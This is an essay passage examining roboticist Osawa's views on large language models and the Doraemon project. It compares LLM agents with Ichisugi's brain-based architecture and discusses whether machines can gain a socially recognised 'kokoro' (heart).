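Osawa and Imai begin the abstract of their 2017 paper on rodent-level machines by remarking that the success of deep learning had led to an expectation of human-level AGI. They don't argue for this expectation or suggest that deep learning alone would be enough. They then turn to the road maps to AGI that researchers were publishing at the time, including the biologically inspired one to which their paper contributes.

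Language had little place in this work. Minidora could not speak, and in September 2023 Osawa and colleagues were still publishing on the word game *shiritori* and how its clues affect the inference of meaning from "quasi" natural language. That year Osawa told AD STUDIES about repeatedly reaching the limits of one approach, then coming across something new and thinking it might bring a breakthrough. LLMs do not come up in the interview, but Osawa soon took them up in much the same way.

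By March 2024 Osawa had co-written a symposium paper on AI that reads people's intentions. According to the publication list in artience's announcement of its work with the laboratory, the paper combined conversational generative AI with a model of others, the component Osawa wants robots to use for sensing minds. Osawa's research report for fiscal 2024 describes two methods, LEC and CEL, the second of which builds the model of others into the LLM. Osawa reported better performance with LEC, won a national grant for early-career researchers to continue the work from fiscal 2025, and began extending it from Japanese to other languages.

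In January 2025 Osawa told tourism.jp that ChatGPT's arrival was "both expected and unexpected", because Osawa had predicted only that something unpredictable would happen. Osawa's laboratory has a saying that predicting the future is unnecessary and meaningless. Osawa then discussed whether people are ready to accept a technology that arrives unpredictably, as one would expect from someone who defines success by recognition.

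### What the Japanese interview says

Osawa discusses this most fully in the winter 2026 interview with Keio University. According to the English version, Osawa at first avoided natural-language approaches because they might obscure the essence of intelligence, but later realised that LLMs "capture something fundamental about intelligence" and began using them. Osawa also says that creating a caring heart is still difficult with conventional deep learning alone.

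The Japanese original in Keio's magazine 塾 (*Juku*) differs on each of these points. Osawa's early, narrower worry was that if Doraemon used words superficially, the essential part of intelligence would become harder to see. A chatbot can tell an upset child "that must have been hard" without having worked out what happened, and a researcher might overestimate how much it understood. A robot that only beeps and gestures avoids this problem because it can't produce stock phrases that people might mistake for understanding.

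Osawa makes a stronger claim about LLMs in the Japanese text than in the English, but presents it as an impression. In the Japanese, Osawa "felt" on seeing LLMs that the technology had captured *chinō no honshitsu*, the essence of intelligence. The English instead uses the verb "realize" and the phrase "something fundamental".

In the Japanese remark, Osawa says that conventional deep learning still has difficulty producing a Doraemon-like *kokoro* that everyone recognises, and that this calls for a new technology. The words "caring" and "alone" do not appear in the Japanese. The phrase "that everyone recognises" ties the remark to Osawa's definition by social recognition, so it concerns what people will accept, not whether a neural network could have feelings.

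These statements are hard to reconcile. Osawa also says that the essence of the intelligence Doraemon needs lies in *kokoro*. If LLMs have captured the essence of intelligence, and that essence is *kokoro*, deep learning should have no trouble producing one. "Conventional" deep learning includes LLMs here, because Osawa has just named ChatGPT as an example of AI built on deep learning. Osawa probably means intelligence in general in one place and the particular kind Doraemon needs in the other. On that reading, an LLM could be a great advance in problem-solving and conversation and still lack what would make people accept it as Doraemon.

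### Whether language models capture the essence of intelligence

Osawa does not say what the essence is, so the claim is hard to test. There is now good evidence for a more modest version, that learning from text gives a machine a general ability to solve problems.

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures their abilities by time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. METR has found that time horizons on its largely software tasks double within months. They were about an hour in March 2025, and agents have since progressed to much longer tasks.

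To finish a long task, an agent has to remember its goal, notice errors, trace them to earlier decisions and change its plan. Programmers do not write these steps into an LLM for each task. In 2017 Yamakawa called for a machine that could solve problems its designers had not foreseen, and LLM agents go a long way towards that, at least for tasks done on a computer.

LLMs also do not fit Yamakawa's old contrast between adult and child AI, because they have learned adult skills such as reasoning and programming from data too. METR's results provide little evidence about child skills, which a robot cat would need to pick things up.

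People often mean more than they say in conversation, so Osawa's laboratory thought it worth adding a model of others to an LLM. In 2024, Strachan and colleagues found that LLMs did as well as people on several tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what others know and want, and better on some. Verma and colleagues found in the same year that trivial or irrelevant changes to the input could disrupt the answers. Companies have since replaced the models used in both studies.

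Even a perfect score on such tests would not show that a model has all the understanding Osawa needs. In the usual test, the model reads a short story and answers one question about what a character believes. A companion robot has to keep its picture of a child up to date all afternoon, drop a guess when the child corrects it and act differently from then on. The second of Osawa's three steps, in which the robot senses minds in people, requires this continuing understanding. The evidence therefore supports Osawa's high opinion of LLMs as problem-solvers more firmly than it supports his use of the word "essence".

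### The brain-based design of 2025

If AGI needed a brain-like architecture, these agents would eventually stop improving at something essential. Ichisugi, who helped found the Whole Brain Architecture study group, thinks this may happen. Ichisugi and colleagues presented their alternative at the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence's conference in May 2025.

Their design centres on a set of behaviour rules, which they associate with the prefrontal cortex. Registers hold the current situation, a separate store holds subgoals, and an associative memory holds facts and past events. In each cycle, which takes perhaps 200 milliseconds, the machine puts what it perceives into the registers, finds rules that match the current state s and subgoal g, and carries out the action a with the highest expected reward, Q(s, g, a). It uses the same procedure to move, speak, recall memories and draw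 inferences. From time to time, it compresses the record of what it has done and seen into more general rules and facts.

One attractive idea is that the machine can learn a routine such as putting up a ladder once and use it both to change a light bulb and to cut a branch, because it values the routine separately from the larger task. Another is that when a rule of inference tends to lead to trouble later, its value falls and the machine uses it less. This lets the machine learn to reason from experience without starting with a complete and consistent logic.

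The demonstrations are much more modest. In one test task, an agent called Alice must fetch a key from one room, carry it to a box in another and use it to get some gold. Ichisugi and colleagues had not yet implemented the whole architecture, and their unsolved problems included enlarging the model of the neocortex and making the learning algorithm faster and more stable. A medium-term goal was a simple game world in which agents would develop their own culture, laws and economy. Ichisugi planned to retire in March 2026 and hoped that other researchers would build on the framework.

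LLM agents already do far more in software than this system has been shown to do. The comparison is a little unfair because a handful of researchers built this system, while some of the world's richest companies built the agents. But money cannot fully explain the gap, because the brain-based approach was supposed to save effort by narrowing the search for a design.

### The brain-based reply

Ichisugi and colleagues made several objections to LLMs, some of which have held up better than others. They cited a study in which even GPT-4o and o1-preview, two OpenAI models from 2024, did worse on mathematical problems that included irrelevant information. They concluded that the models mostly match patterns and do not reason logically. They also thought that adding parameters and data had already reached its limit, and that longer thinking would only string together imprecise inferences.

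By late 2026 these particular objections had become much weaker. AI systems had produced computer-checked proofs of famous open problems in mathematics, and the time horizons that METR measures had kept growing. Errors evidently do not have to accumulate as tasks get longer. In software, one reason may be that an agent can run its program to check whether it works.

Other objections concern how an LLM stores what it knows. Ichisugi and colleagues say that it can keep its internal state only as the text of a conversation, which is ambiguous and inefficient to search. They also say that it cannot directly represent a sensory image that does not fit into a sequence of tokens, the units of text it works with, and that it has difficulty continually adding to its knowledge through conversation and reading. A long software task doesn't test this continual learning very well, because the agent can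 succeed without remembering next month what a user taught it today.

Memory matters a good deal for Doraemon, and Osawa's 2015 hippocampus model addressed a version of this problem. If LLMs keep having trouble with memory, research on the hippocampus could still supply a useful component, though this would be a much smaller role for the brain than providing the plan of the whole machine.

Ichisugi and colleagues also cite a 2025 report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76 per cent of respondents doubted that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. This is weak support for copying the brain, because a researcher can think that LLMs need better memory or planning and still expect engineers to invent both without studying the brain. In the slides, Ichisugi and colleagues also compare the new design to an LLM. The design infers one proposition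 at a time and adds it to memory, much as an LLM infers one token at a time and adds it to the conversation.

In the slides, Ichisugi calls taking hints from the brain a short cut, but does not quite say that AGI needs a brain-like architecture. Ichisugi also suggests that the weaknesses of LLMs might prevent human-level intelligence. "Short cut" implies that the brain-inspired route is faster, but on present evidence LLMs have been faster. Yamakawa has more recently proposed using brain-like AGI as an intermediary between humans and a superintelligence. That proposal does not depend on which route is faster, since it would make sense even if the superintelligence came from LLMs.

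Osawa does not hold the strong claim either. The title of Osawa's 2016 paper with Yamakawa and Matsuo calls the brain-based approach "a feasible way", which leaves room for others. In the Keio interview, Osawa's answer to the shortcomings of deep learning is HAI that draws on neuroscience and cognitive science, not a brain-like architecture. Osawa also expects to adopt whatever new technologies appear in the next 10 or 20 years if they help to build Doraemon, which suggests that Osawa does not think only one kind of architecture could work.

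### Whether deep learning can produce a heart

Osawa holds that deep learning has not yet produced the *kokoro* Doraemon needs. Under the strict definition this is almost certainly true, because some people will refuse to see a mind in any chatbot. But the same people would probably refuse to see one in the robots that HAI researchers build, so a chatbot's failure to meet this definition doesn't show that deep learning is the problem.

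HAI is also a field of study, not a technique that competes with deep learning, and a robot from an HAI laboratory may well run on a deep-learning model. Osawa's remark is most usefully read as saying that a better model will not be enough unless somebody also studies how people come to sense a mind. Okada's rubbish-bin robot supports this point, since it has hardly any intelligence of its own but still gets people to help it.

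In a small experiment by Iida and Osawa, participants gave higher ratings for mind to an AI that spoke of wishes and beliefs. Developers can easily make an LLM produce such sentences. If the result holds up with more people, a system built entirely on deep learning could gain recognition through a change of wording, without new technology.

Suppose that 60 of 100 people who use a chatbot say that it has a mind. Under Osawa's relaxed rule for communities, those 60 could form a community in which the chatbot does have one, and deep learning would have succeeded where Osawa says it struggles. The strict rule would not be met, because the other 40 did not recognise a mind. A critic of defining minds by social recognition could reply that the 60 were responding to fluent talk, and that recognition is therefore a poor guide to minds. If only five people had said yes, Osawa's remark about deep learning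 would look right and the critic would have a weaker case against the definition, but a socially recognised Doraemon would seem further away.

Osawa's other relaxation concerns what people believe after interacting with the machine for some time, so it also matters when they are asked. A chatbot might impress someone on the first day but lose their confidence in the third week by forgetting that their grandmother is sick. People need to be asked separately about any bond with the machine, since a person can miss a chatbot, as they might miss an old car, without thinking it has a mind.

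LLMs also make it harder to apply Iida and Osawa's condition that the AI itself must come to believe, by a sound method, that it has a mind. An LLM learns from writing by people who take their own minds for granted, and developers can train it to affirm or deny having one. Its answer is therefore poor evidence either way. To apply the condition, researchers would have to find out how the LLM arrived at its answer.

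A robot that speaks fluently and solves problems by itself also poses a practical difficulty, because it needs much less help from people. Minidora was supposed to win people over partly by needing their help, and Osawa still tells Keio that human support lowers the technical hurdles. Osawa now wants a Doraemon that connects with people through both *kokoro* (heart) and *kotoba* (words). The laboratory could test whether the words hinder that connection by giving the same robot to two groups of families, with full speech in one group and only beeps and gestures in the other, and asking both groups after several months whether the robot has a mind.
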